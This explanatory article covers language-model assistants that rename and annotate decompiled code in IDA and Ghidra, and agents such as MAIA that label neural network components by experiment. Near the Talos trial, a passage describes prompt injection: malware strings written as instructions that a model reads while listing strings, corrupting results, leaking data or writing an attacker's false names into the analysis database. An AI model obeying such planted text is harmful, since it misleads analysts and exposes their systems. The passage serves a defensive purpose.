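# Machine-written annotations: language-model assistants in reverse-engineering tools and agents that label neural network components

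## Annotations in program databases and in neural network catalogues

An annotation is a name, type, comment or label that someone attaches to part of a program or neural network to describe what that part does. Software analysts write annotations during reverse engineering, the study of programs whose source code they do not have. Researchers write them for the internal units of neural networks, which have no descriptions after training. Writing annotations by hand is slow because one program can contain thousands of functions, and one network can contain far more units than that.

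Language models now write annotations for both programs and neural networks. For software, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, found 48 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2026. The uses they describe include naming functions and variables, summarising code and annotating a program's logic.

### What a compiler discards and a decompiler rebuilds

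Programmers write source code in a language such as C, naming functions and variables and adding comments for later readers. A compiler translates this code into machine instructions, stored in a file called a binary. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes compilation as a chain of steps, each of which drops information that human readers need but the processor does not. Machine code has no place for comments, names or types. An optimising compiler also copies small functions into the functions that call them, merges identical code and deletes code that can never run.

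A compiler can preserve some names by adding a symbol table, which lists functions and global variables with their addresses, and debugging information, which links machine code to source lines and variable names. Vendors usually remove both before release. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes this "stripping" as standard practice, and it slows competitors and attackers considerably. Two useful kinds of text remain: the names of functions imported from shared libraries, such as `malloc`, as *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026) notes, and the text strings that the program itself uses.

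A disassembler prints machine instructions in readable form, roughly one line for each. A decompiler turns them into C-like code. According to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a decompiler usually translates the instructions into an intermediate language, maps the possible paths through a function, traces how data moves along them, infers types, and finally writes out loops and conditions. IDA, a commercial product of Hex-Rays, and Ghidra, open source since 2019, are widely used tools that do both.

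Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* that a decompiler builds a new higher-level version of a program from whatever the binary still contains, aiming to preserve its behaviour. The result is not the original source. A bitmap-handling function in *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) shows what can be lost. In the source, the function `bmp_create` stores a number in a field named `stride`. After decompilation, the function is called `sub_401580`, and the same line writes to a memory address 8 bytes past the value `a1`. The arithmetic is intact, but a reader has to work out that `a1` is a picture.

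### A function before and after annotation

Here is an invented but typical function as a decompiler might show it.

```c
int sub_401A30(unsigned char *a1, int a2, unsigned char *a3)
{
  unsigned int v3 = 0;
  int v4 = 0;
  int v5 = 0;

  for ( int i = 0; i < a2 && a1[i] != 61; ++i )
  {
    v3 = byte_404060[a1[i]] | (v3 << 6);
    v4 += 6;
    if ( v4 >= 8 )
    {
      v4 -= 8;
      a3[v5++] = v3 >> v4;
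    }
  }
  return v5;
}
```

According to Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #34*, IDA generates a placeholder name such as `sub_401A30` when it has nothing better. The prefix `sub_` marks a subroutine, `byte_` marks a byte of data, and the rest is normally the address. When Schwartz, a computer security researcher, decompiled a function with Ghidra, the tool named it `FUN_0010b1b0` and its parameters `param_1` and `param_2`, both of type `undefined8`. A C compiler rejected the output because that type was not defined.

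An experienced analyst would probably recognise `sub_401A30` quickly as a Base64 decoder. It looks up each character in a table, collects six bits at a time, emits a byte whenever it has eight bits, and stops at character 61, the equals sign. Base64 is a common way of writing arbitrary bytes as plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines the standard alphabet of 64 characters, each worth six bits, so that four characters carry three bytes, with equals signs as padding at the end. For instance, the characters in `Zm9v` stand for the values 25, 38, 61 and 47. Writing these as six-bit numbers in a row and splitting the result into bytes gives the text "foo".

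Having worked this out, the analyst renames things, sets types and adds a comment:

```c
// Decodes Base64 text up to the first '='. Returns bytes written.
int base64_decode(const unsigned char *text, int text_len,
                  unsigned char *out)
{
  unsigned int bits = 0;
  int bit_count = 0;
  int written = 0;

  for ( int i = 0; i < text_len && text[i] != '='; ++i )
  {
    bits = base64_values[text[i]] | (bits << 6);
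    bit_count += 6;
    if ( bit_count >= 8 )
    {
      bit_count -= 8;
      out[written++] = bits >> bit_count;
    }
  }
  return written;
}
```

The new names are stored in the analysis database, the file in which IDA or Ghidra keeps a program and all its annotations. The program itself does not change. Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #174* lists the contents of IDA's database as a copy of the data loaded from the program, a library of types, and the names, comments and function boundaries that the tool or the user has added. Analysts can return to the file later or pass it to a colleague.

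An annotation made in one part of the database can also appear in others. According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Window*, any change to a name, type or comment makes the tool decompile the displayed function again with the change included. Once `sub_401A30` has been renamed `base64_decode`, every function that calls it shows the new name at the call, whether or not that name is correct. An analyst who opens one of those callers may never look inside the renamed function.

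Types deserve more caution than names because they alter the decompiled code itself. Ghidra's *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler* warns that the decompiler treats an annotated type as fixed, even where its own analysis would have found a better one, and that an incorrect type can make the output worse. Once committed, a function's parameter types also affect how Ghidra decompiles the functions that call it. Hex-Rays similarly warns IDA users that wrong function types lead to wrong output.

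### A neuron before and after annotation

A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input or region of an input. Training sets the weights that determine those numbers. Nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron should respond to, so at first it is identified only by its layer and index.

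To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start with its exemplars, the inputs that strongly activate it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, an automatic labelling method for vision networks. The paper defines the exemplar set as E = {x : f(x) > η}, where f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and η is a threshold. This set is far too large to look through, so MILAN keeps the 15 images with the highest activation, each with a mask over the regions where the neuron fired.

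The counterpart to the Base64 function is a neuron from that work, in a network that classifies scenes. Before annotation, a researcher has the neuron's position in the network and a set of images with highlighted regions. Annotation adds a label, a short description of what the neuron responds to, which here is patches of grass near animals. Someone who glanced at the highlighted regions might have written "grass", which is plausible but incomplete because the neuron does not respond to grass with no animals nearby.

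MILAN chooses among candidate descriptions by a rule that guards against vagueness. It looks for the description d with the highest value of log p(d | E) − log p(d). The quantity p(d | E) is high when a person would be likely to describe those image regions with d, and subtracting log p(d) penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. (In practice the method gives the penalty a reduced weight, since at full strength it produces clumsy sentences.)

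Some neurons have more than one meaning. Another neuron in the same work responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Mixed neurons are one reason many researchers now label features instead. A feature is a weighted combination of many neurons, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input. They hope each direction will represent something simpler than a neuron does. Features also have exemplars, which in a language model are passages of text. "Component" covers neurons, features and any other part of a network that can be labelled.

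The labels go into catalogues, which pair each component with its exemplars and description. The catalogue behind MILAN contains descriptions by three people for each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. The labels have no effect on the network, so an error in a label changes only what readers believe.

### Models that call tools

A language model is a neural network that continues a given text, called the prompt, piece by piece. Developers train it further to follow instructions. By itself it only produces text, but it can use other software through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt.

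An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses each result to choose the next step. In a session from *CREBench* (2026), a benchmark for reverse engineering of cryptographic programs, the agent first ran a command that identifies file types, which showed that the file was a stripped 64-bit Linux program. It then listed the contents of the folder of decompiled functions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a program expose its functions to a language model as callable tools. *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes such a setup for IDA. A plugin inside IDA carries out actions such as decompiling a function or renaming a variable, and a server presents those actions to the model with instructions for using them. Because renaming is one of the tools, the model can write its guesses directly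 into the analysis database.

An annotator with tools may only read, or it may also test. A reading annotator infers a name or label from the code or exemplars it has, even if it made many tool calls to fetch them. A testing annotator chooses inputs or changes, observes the result and revises its hypothesis before it writes. For the Base64 function, testing could mean running the code on `Zm9v` and checking that it returns "foo". For the neuron, it could mean showing the network a meadow with no animals in it. MAIA, the best-known agent for labelling network components, runs experiments of this general kind. The finished label looks the same whether or not it was tested, so annotations need provenance, a record of who or what wrote them, when, and on what evidence.

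### Where programs and networks differ

Researchers can compile a program twice, keep the debugging information in one copy, strip it from the other, and compare the names a model guesses with those the program's author chose. Koller and Schmidt built their benchmark this way from 15 small C programs. Optimisation made this harder because it breaks the link between a function in the source and a function in the binary. As they raised the optimisation level, the number of functions they could evaluate fell from 220 to 132, and the share of eligible functions that passed all eight of their checks for a reliable match fell from 87.2% to 65.9%.

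Even a reliable match supplies only one of the acceptable names. If the programmer had called the Base64 function `from_text`, the guess `base64_decode` would score zero on a measure that counts shared words, although most analysts would prefer it. An analyst studying unknown malware has no original names to compare with, so a benchmark score is at best a guide to how far to trust a model on that program.

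A network component never had a name, so there is no original name to recover. The MILAN researchers compared the method's labels with descriptions from crowdworkers who had looked at the same kind of exemplar sets. High agreement would mean that the method describes those images much as people do, but it could not reveal a mistake that both make because the images leave something out. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents the comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the labels are reliable.

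The other difference is how much of the behaviour an annotator can see. Decompiled code covers every input, including ones that nobody has tried. Josefsson's standard requires a decoder to reject characters outside the alphabet unless another specification says otherwise. A careful reader of `base64_decode` can see, without running it, that it does not reject them and instead uses whatever value the table holds.

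That completeness has limits. Ghidra may leave out blocks of code that it classifies as unreachable, and wrong types can distort the code that remains. A function's behaviour can also depend on data stored elsewhere in the program, as it does here with the 64 values in `base64_values`. If the program's author had shuffled those values to make a private encoding, the decompiled function would look the same, and an annotator who read only the function would wrongly call it a Base64 decoder.

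Exemplars leave much more unknown. Fifteen images that very strongly activate a neuron don't show what activates it moderately, how it responds to kinds of image missing from the dataset, or what later layers do with its output. The network's weights determine the neuron's response to every possible image, just as machine code determines what a function does. But no tool yet makes those weights readable the way a decompiler makes machine code readable, so anyone who wants to know how the grass neuron responds to an unfamiliar image generally has to run the network.

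## Language-model assistants that write into IDA and Ghidra

A language model can write into an analysis database through a plugin or an MCP server. A plugin can send the model one decompiled function and apply the answer, so the analyst controls the model's input. An MCP server lets the model call IDA or Ghidra operations as tools, and the model's calls determine what it reads and changes. The plugins are older and easier to supervise. The best-known MCP servers date from March 2025, and a model can use one of them to rename dozens of functions in a single session.

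### Plugins that send one function at a time

*Gepetto* (JusticeRage, 2022) is an IDA plugin that explains decompiled functions and renames their variables. aiDAPal, ReverserAI and DAILA have the same basic design.

Suppose an analyst has opened `sub_401A30`, the Base64 decoder shown earlier, in IDA's pseudocode window. The analyst chooses the plugin's rename command from the context menu or presses Ctrl+Alt+R, which starts a short series of steps. The prompt and reply below are illustrations.

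1. The plugin gets the text of the function from IDA's decompiler.
2. It puts that text into a prompt with an instruction, such as "Suggest better variable names. Reply only with a JSON object that maps each old name to a new one." (JSON is a text format that programs can read easily.)
3. The model replies with `{"v3": "bits", "v4": "bit_count", "v5": "written"}`.
4. The plugin reads the pairs and tells IDA to rename each variable.

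The reply needs a fixed format, such as a list of pairs that matches `v3` with `bits`, because the plugin is ordinary software and cannot reliably pick a name out of a paragraph of advice. This may be why JusticeRage lists one model, Mixtral-8x22B from the provider Together, as not supporting variable renaming.

The model's only input is the prompt, which omits the table at `byte_404060`, so the model cannot rule out the private encoding described earlier.

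In early testing, JusticeRage found that names improved when the user first asked for an explanation of the function, and assumed this was because the model used its own comment. Errors in the explanation would presumably carry over into the names too. Replies also vary from run to run. JusticeRage suggests repeating the command if the first answer is unsatisfactory, but the answer that reads best is not necessarily correct.

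Gepetto renames variables automatically, and its README doesn't mention a preview. But the analyst starts each rename by hand and has the function on screen when the names change, so they have a fair chance of noticing a bad name.

### Servers that let the model choose its own calls

LaurieWired's *GhidraMCP* (2025) is a server for Ghidra whose repository dates from 23 March 2025. Duncan Ogilvie (mrexodia) followed two days later with a repository for IDA, *ida-pro-mcp* (2025). angr's *MCP Server* documents a server inside angr management, the graphical interface of the open-source analysis framework angr. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *OGhidra 3* is an assistant for Ghidra with its own window and buttons. 13bm's *GhidraMCP*, a separate project with the same title as LaurieWired's, offers 70 tools.

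The analyst types a request into an MCP client such as Claude Desktop, which connects the model to its tools. The client sends the model the request and a description of every available tool. It then passes the model's calls to the server and the results back to the model until the model replies with an answer instead of a call.

The three servers below cover much the same ground, although their tools have different names. The table gives examples, not complete lists.

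| Operation | mrexodia's *IDA Pro MCP* | angr management | 13bm's *GhidraMCP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: list functions | `list_funcs` | `list_functions` | `list_functions` |
| Read: show code | `decompile`, `disasm` | `get_decompilation`, `get_disassembly` | `decompile_function`, `disassemble_function` |
| Read: find callers | `xrefs_to` | `get_xrefs` | `get_xrefs_to` |
| Read: find text strings | `find_regex` | `get_strings` | `list_strings` |
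| Write: rename | `rename` | `rename_function`, `rename_variable` | `rename_function`, `rename_variable` |
| Write: set types | `set_type`, `declare_type` | `set_variable_type`, `set_function_prototype` | `set_local_variable_type`, `set_function_prototype` |
| Write: comment | `set_comments` | `set_comment` | `set_decompiler_comment` |
| Write: change program bytes | `patch`, `patch_asm` | none listed | `patch_bytes` |
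| Run or simulate code | `dbg_start` and other debugger tools | none listed | `emulate_function` |

Unlike the other kinds of writing, patching changes the copy of the program inside the analysis database. A wrong name misdescribes the code, but after a patch, anyone who decompiles the function sees instructions that the original file does not contain.

OGhidra runs the model in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, reviews the results, and then either plans again or answers. The example configuration sets five steps per cycle and three cycles. Because the model reviews its own work, this step doesn't replace having a person check the names. OGhidra also has a "Rename All Functions" button, which can process only functions with generic names, focus on functions relevant to security, or cover the whole program. Saved sessions keep the model's summaries of functions, which later questions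 can retrieve, so an early mistake can become context for a later answer.

### Naming the Base64 function and then its caller

With the tools of IDA Pro MCP, a model that has to name the functions in a program might work as follows.

1. It calls `list_funcs` and picks `sub_401A30`, which still has a placeholder name.
2. It calls `decompile` and recognises the pattern of a Base64 decoder, which stops at character 61.
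3. It calls `int_convert`, a tool for converting numbers, which shows that 61 is the equals sign.
4. It calls `get_bytes` to read the table at `byte_404060`. In standard Base64 the letter `Z` has the value 25. The character code of `Z` is 90, so the byte 90 places into the table should be 25, or 19 in hexadecimal.
5. It calls `rename` to change the function's name to `base64_decode` and to give the variables better names. It then calls `set_type` and `set_comments`.
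6. It calls `xrefs_to` and finds that `sub_401C80` calls the renamed function.
7. It calls `decompile` on `sub_401C80`.

The last call might return this:

```c
int sub_401C80(int a1)
{
  char v2[1024];
  char v3[768];
  int v4 = recv(a1, v2, 1024, 0);
  int v5 = base64_decode(v2, v4, v3);
  return sub_401D10(v3, v5);
}
```

The imported function `recv` receives data from a network connection. The model can now call `rename` again and name the caller `receive_base64_message`.

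The protocol doesn't require the model to read the table in step 4, and a model that skips that step will probably write the same name. When the model then names the caller, it relies on two names in the code: `recv`, which comes from the program's list of imports, and `base64_decode`, which the model itself guessed a few calls earlier. The decompiled text presents both in the same way. If the table turns out to hold a private encoding, `base64_decode` and the caller's new name are both wrong, and an analyst could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

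### When edits take effect and how to reverse them

The documentation of the main tools describes a model's edits to the database as taking effect directly, without waiting for the analyst's approval.

| Tool | How edits take effect | Limits in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| JusticeRage's *Gepetto* | The plugin renames variables on request | One function per command |
| LaurieWired's *GhidraMCP* | The model renames methods and data automatically | None |
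| mrexodia's *IDA Pro MCP* | Tools change the open database | Debugger tools need the setting `?ext=dbg` |
| angr management | Changes appear live in the window | Saving over an existing database needs `overwrite` |
| 13bm's *GhidraMCP* | Tools change the open program | An optional key controls who can connect |
| LLNL's *OGhidra* | Buttons rename one function or all of them | Settings cap the number of steps and cycles |

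None of these documents describes a step for the analyst to approve edits, or a command that reverses the model's edits. IDA and Ghidra have their own undo commands, but the documents do not cover how those commands treat edits from a plugin or server, such as whether one undo reverses a single rename or a whole batch. An analyst can test this on a copy of the database.

Many MCP clients can ask the user for approval before they run a tool, even when the server has no approval step of its own. That works for a handful of calls but becomes impractical when a model makes hundreds.

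angr management gives the analyst the most help in following a session. Its history panel lists every call with the time, the tool, the arguments, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. But angr does not list the previous value among these details. The panel may show that the model changed a variable's type without showing what the type was before.

A cruder way to reverse an assistant's edits is to return to a saved copy of the database. When IDA Pro MCP runs without IDA's window, its `idb_close` command saves the database unless the caller sets `save=False`. Closing without saving discards the good edits along with the bad ones. Hex-Rays' *What's new?* (2026) describes a version of the Teams add-on for IDA 9.4 that works with Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. A team could commit the database before a bulk rename and return to that version if the new names were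 bad.

IDA Pro MCP sensibly requires a special setting for its debugger tools, because starting a debugger runs the program, which may be malware. mrexodia's *IDA Pro MCP Server* describes another, stricter version that requires the `--unsafe` flag for destructive operations as well. But the README lists no comparable condition for `py_eval`, which runs any Python code inside IDA, and such code can control the debugger and write files. Hiding the debugger tools therefore makes accidents less likely, but it is not a security boundary.

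*IDA Pro MCP Fusion*, another server for IDA, offers read-only profiles, which suit analysts who want answers about a program but prefer to enter the names themselves.

### The warning about numbers and the suggested prompt

mrexodia warns users of IDA Pro MCP that language models tend to hallucinate, meaning that they make up facts, and that converting between integers and bytes is especially error-prone. A language model produces digits in the same way as words, by predicting what comes next, so a wrong conversion can look as fluent as a right one.

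Reverse engineering requires many such conversions. Common PC processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the four bytes `01 23 45 67` hold the hexadecimal number 67452301. MD5, an algorithm for computing a file's fingerprint, starts from that number, and analysts look for it to recognise MD5 in compiled code. A model that reads the bytes from left to right gets 01234567 and may miss the algorithm. The tool `int_convert` avoids this error by doing the conversion in ordinary code, if the model calls it.

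The README's suggested prompt is for a crackme, a practice program that usually accepts only the right password. The prompt asks the model to:

- read the decompiled code and add comments with its findings
- give variables and functions more descriptive names
- correct types where necessary, especially those of pointers and arrays
- look at the disassembly if it needs more detail
- never convert number bases itself
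- work out the solution from the disassembly and simple Python scripts, without brute force
- write a report of its findings and steps, and ask the user for feedback on the password it finds.

mrexodia calls this prompt a first experiment. It gives the model no instruction to leave a placeholder name alone when the evidence is weak, or to mark a name as uncertain. For a crackme this matters little, because the program itself shows whether the password is right. Unknown malware provides no such check on a function name.

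The README also includes a longer prompt by another user, can1357, which tells the model not to rely on old, incorrect comments and to base its conclusions on analysis rather than assumptions. These instructions address the problem of early guesses influencing later ones, although a model may not follow them.

Models also perform poorly on obfuscated code, which a programmer has deliberately made hard to read. mrexodia advises analysts to undo the obfuscation before using a model. This includes decrypting strings, recovering the names of imported functions that the program has replaced with hashes, and restoring the normal order of scrambled code. The README also recommends identifying standard library functions with Lumina or FLIRT, which compare code with functions that people have already named. These names give the model more reliable information than its own guesses.

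### Cisco Talos's trial on malware

Talos tried IDA Pro MCP on an old sample from the IcedID malware family. The sample was small, with about 37 functions, and other analysts had already documented it well. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cloud model from February 2025, with Devstral, which they ran on a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card. They connected both models to IDA through Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code.

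Each model received three prompts. One asked it to start at the program's entry point and follow the calls from there. Another asked about a single function, and the last asked it to name and comment on every function that still had a placeholder name.

| Prompt | Model | API cost | Time | Tasks | Functions analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow calls from the entry point | Claude | $2.91 | 18 min 0 s | 161 | 13 |
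| Follow calls from the entry point | Devstral | $0 | 22 min 34 s | 28 | 4 |
| Explain one function | Claude | $1.09 | 4 min 0 s | 30 | 1 |
| Explain one function | Devstral | $0 | 18 min 1 s | 25 | 4 |
| Name all remaining functions | Claude | $13.24 | 11 min 24 s | 328 | 20 |
| Name all remaining functions | Devstral | $0 | 46 min 8 s | 106 | 30 |

The zero cost listed for Devstral excludes the computer and electricity. Claude's 328 tasks in the last row average about one every two seconds, too fast for a person to check each one before it runs.

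Talos compared the resulting function names with human-written names from Lumina and judged both models' names close to the expected results. It considered some of Claude's names, such as `VIBE_CountRunningProcesses`, more informative than the human ones. The models differed more in how they annotated the code inside functions. In the function that sends web requests, Devstral left variables such as `v15` and `v28` unchanged and wrote very basic comments, while Claude renamed the variables and described what the code did.

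The Talos test is weak evidence about accuracy because it covered one program and did not report how many names were wrong. The researchers also acknowledged that the models' training data might have included published analyses of the sample, so a model could have recalled a name without working it out from the code. Talos concluded that such tools can help analysts but did not measure whether anyone worked faster or understood the program better. Both models are more than a year old, so the costs and error patterns may not apply to current ones.

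The trial is more informative about practical obstacles. The main one was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Every tool description and result takes up space in it, and a simple query could use several hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. When a prompt is too long for the window, the software may cut part of it off. Talos suspected this was why Devstral kept losing its instructions and stopping after about a dozen functions. The researchers added an instruction in capital letters not to stop, but they still had to submit the last prompt several times.

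Changing the size of the context window did not solve this. Smaller windows caused too many hallucinations because the model no longer had the relevant code. Larger ones did not fit on the graphics card and slowed the work severely. Talos settled on 100,000 tokens, which still left the CPU doing 60% of the work.

Cost was the obstacle with Claude, since the three prompts came to $17.24 for a small program. Talos ran them in one conversation to keep Claude's earlier findings, which probably made the last prompt more expensive because the earlier material counted as input again. Malware with hundreds of functions could cost far more to analyze. Using a cloud model also meant sending information about the file to an outside company, which an employer or client may forbid.

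The wording of the prompt also affected the findings. When Talos told the models the file was malicious, they treated every function as malicious, so the researchers called it an "unknown file" instead. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes a similar precaution in an MCP server for REMnux, a Linux toolkit for malware analysis. If an analysis tool flags the Windows function `GetProcAddress`, the server tells the model that most Windows programs use it. Zeltser advises analysts to treat the model's conclusions as hypotheses to verify.

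Talos also told the models to begin every new function name with `VIBE_`. The prefix shows later readers which names came from a model. In the last prompt it also marked progress, because Talos told the models to skip functions that already had it. A wrong name from an earlier prompt would therefore have stayed in place, and the models would have read it as context for the remaining functions.

The assistants also raised a security concern, because malware authors can place text in a program that looks like an instruction to a model, an attack known as prompt injection. The model reads that text when it lists the program's strings. Talos warns that such attacks can corrupt the results, leak confidential data or run code, and that an MCP server from an unknown developer may be malicious. A model with access to renaming tools could write an attacker's false names into the database. Zeltser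 recommends running REMnux in an isolated, disposable environment, which limits the damage to the analyst's systems but does not make the names more reliable.

### The tools in 2026

In June and July 2026, Hex-Rays' documentation still described connecting IDA to a model through a community-maintained server. Hex-Rays has since announced an official server that is free, open source and not tied to a particular model. According to Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib*, this server can attach to a database that is open in IDA's window or start IDA without a window. A notice in one copy of mrexodia's *IDA Pro MCP* recommends the official server over that project.

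Running these tools without a graphical interface is becoming more common. mrexodia no longer recommends the plugin for IDA's graphical interface and directs users to a version that can run in the background. bethington's *Ghidra MCP Server* offers more than 200 tools for Ghidra, with or without its window. When an assistant works in the background, the analyst does not see each name change and may first see the new names in the finished database.

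Hex-Rays also documents a method with no fixed set of tools, in which the model writes a Python script, runs it on the binary and reads the output. Hex-Rays claims that Code Mode, a feature of the official server, reduces token use by about 20%. Scripts make bulk changes easier, but they make a session harder to follow, because a single script can rename hundreds of functions and a log that records only tool calls would contain one entry for all of them.

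Hex-Rays is also building agents into its own products. Its post *IDA 9.5 Beta is available* lists the official MCP server and Assist, which the company's *What's New in IDA Home 9.5* describes as an agent that reverse engineers alongside the user. Hex-Rays has bought the company HexAI and plans to launch an agent platform for security research in early 2027.

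## Agents that label network components by running experiments

The first programs that labelled network components automatically used a model to describe each component from its exemplars in a single pass. MAIA and its successors run experiments before choosing a label, but researchers have found it hard to establish whether the experiments produce better labels.

### Single-pass labels and the FIND benchmark

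MILAN labels vision neurons in a single pass. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, applies the same idea to text. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and explains what the passages have in common.

OpenAI's method also scores the explanation. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about classifiers that work through named concepts, uses a version of this score. After a language model has described a concept, it receives only the description and 20 new documents. Ten strongly activate the concept, and the other ten activate it weakly or not at all. The model rates how strongly each document is likely to activate the concept, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the real activations.

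A low score can expose a bad description, but a single-pass method takes no further step. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), who introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, consider such methods useful almost entirely for suggesting hypotheses. The descriptions cover a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise.

*FIND* (2023), an earlier benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, consists of functions whose structure the researchers know. A language-model agent chooses its own inputs to a function it cannot look inside, reads the outputs and writes a description. Researchers can compare this description with others or use it to predict the function's behaviour.

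The agent's description improves only if the agent comes up with inputs on which its current guess could fail. Suppose a hidden function takes the name of a country and returns 1 if the country has a Pacific coast and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for Japan, Mexico and Peru, but a function that returned 1 for every country would do the same. Testing Bolivia, which has no coast, rules that out because the function returns 0. The agent might then guess "countries with a coast", but the function also returns 0 for Portugal, whose coast is on the Atlantic.

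*FIND* concluded that methods based only on the language models of 2023 were unlikely to robustly automate even high-level interpretability tasks. Its agents also worked only with text. An agent needs to make and look at pictures to study a neuron in a vision network the same way.

### How MAIA tests a neuron

MAIA is built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. Its prompt contains the documentation for two Python objects, `system` and `tools`, followed by a task such as describing one neuron. MAIA works in the usual agent loop, but it writes short programs that can combine several functions of these objects instead of calling one tool at a time.

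| Object | Function | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `system` | `neuron` | The neuron's activation on each image, and copies of the images with the most active regions highlighted |
| `tools` | `dataset_exemplars` | The 15 images from a standard photo collection, ImageNet's validation set, that activate the neuron most |
| `tools` | `text2image` | New images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes from written prompts |
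| `tools` | `edit_images` | Copies of existing images, changed according to written instructions |
| `tools` | `describe_images`, `summarize_images` | A description of the highlighted regions, or of what several images have in common |

Another function, `log_experiment`, saves results for later steps.

The grass neuron from the start of this reference is a good case for these tools. The session below is invented, including the activation values, and the code is simplified.

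MAIA usually begins with the exemplars. Here the highlighted regions all show grass, so its first hypothesis is "grass". But most of the pictures also contain animals, which suggests a rival hypothesis, "grass near animals". The exemplars cannot separate the two, so MAIA generates pictures that can:

```python
def execute_command(system, tools):
    prompts = ["an empty green meadow",
               "sheep in a green meadow",
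               "sheep on a sandy beach"]
    images = tools.text2image(prompts)
    activations, highlighted = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, highlighted, prompts)
```

The activations are 0.8 for the empty meadow, 7.2 for the sheep in the meadow and 0.9 for the sheep on the beach. Neither grass nor sheep alone was enough to produce a high activation.

A third possibility is that the neuron responds to grass around any large object. MAIA makes two edited copies of the picture of sheep in a meadow, one with a tractor in place of the sheep and one with horses. The neuron's activation is 1.1 for the tractor and 6.8 for the horses. In the pictures with high activations, the highlighted regions cover the grass and leave out the animals. MAIA therefore revises its label to "grass surrounding animals".

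An image generator may put a cow in the "empty" meadow, so the agent has to check the picture before interpreting the value. One picture per condition is also very little evidence, since an unusual colour or camera angle could explain a low value.

In one example from the MAIA paper, the agent generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to see whether the setting mattered. In another, it edited antelope horns onto a horse, a combination that a collection of real photographs is unlikely to contain.

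Rott Shaham and colleagues also tried to keep MAIA's expectations from affecting how it interpreted images. When MAIA calls `describe_images` or `summarize_images`, a new copy of GPT-4V without access to the earlier experiments writes the answer. MAIA tended to use these functions after a hypothesis had failed or when the images were complicated.

### How well MAIA's labels predicted activations

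The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which matches images with captions. MILAN labelled the same neurons, and human experts labelled a random quarter of them, using MAIA's functions to write their own programs.

Since these neurons have no known correct label, the researchers measured how well each label predicted the neuron's response to new images:

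1. For every label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. With labels from MAIA, MILAN and an expert, this gave 42 prompts per neuron.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 received one label at a time and chose the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least.
3. The image generator DALL-E 3 turned the chosen prompts into pictures, and the researchers recorded the neuron's activation on each.

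Pooling all the prompts helps catch incomplete labels. For example, if a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one method's label is just "trains", GPT-4 may choose another method's dog prompt as a poor fit for that label, and the resulting picture will activate the neuron strongly.

In all three networks, the pictures chosen for MAIA's labels produced higher average activations than those chosen for MILAN's. These activations were often about as high as those for the experts' labels. Activations on the unrelated pictures were similar for every method.

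This is reasonable evidence that MAIA's labels were better than MILAN's, but it does not show how complete MAIA's labels were. If all three methods miss the dogs, the pool probably contains no dog prompts, so the test would not reveal the mistake. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly distinguishes between labelling methods and depends on those methods producing relevant prompts.

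The comparison with MILAN also doesn't isolate the effect of MAIA's experiments, because MAIA uses GPT-4V, a much more capable model than MILAN's captioning system from 2022. Some of the improvement may come from the model. A fairer test would give the same model the same evidence with and without the chance to experiment, as researchers later did for language models.

The researchers built synthetic neurons so that the correct labels would be known. Each neuron used a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, set to look for a chosen concept. The neuron's activation was the detector's estimate of the probability that the concept was present, and it highlighted the matching region as a real neuron would. MAIA again did better than MILAN and about as well as the experts. These neurons are probably easier to label than real ones in one respect, because a short phrase is guaranteed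 to describe them.

MAIA still needed human steering. The researchers report that it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples. With the grass neuron, an agent that already favoured "grass" might generate ten pastures with cows in them, get ten high activations and stop. The results would fit its label without testing it against the rival label.

### From images to the features of language models

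Later agents kept most of MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes a network relies on. MAIA had to put each experiment inside one function, whereas SAIA can write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier experiments. It can also use newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenMAIA, another 2025 version, runs on open-source models.

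An agent experimenting on a language model can write the test inputs itself, so it doesn't need an image generator. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system with two parts. One searches for features in response to a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", and the other explains a given feature.

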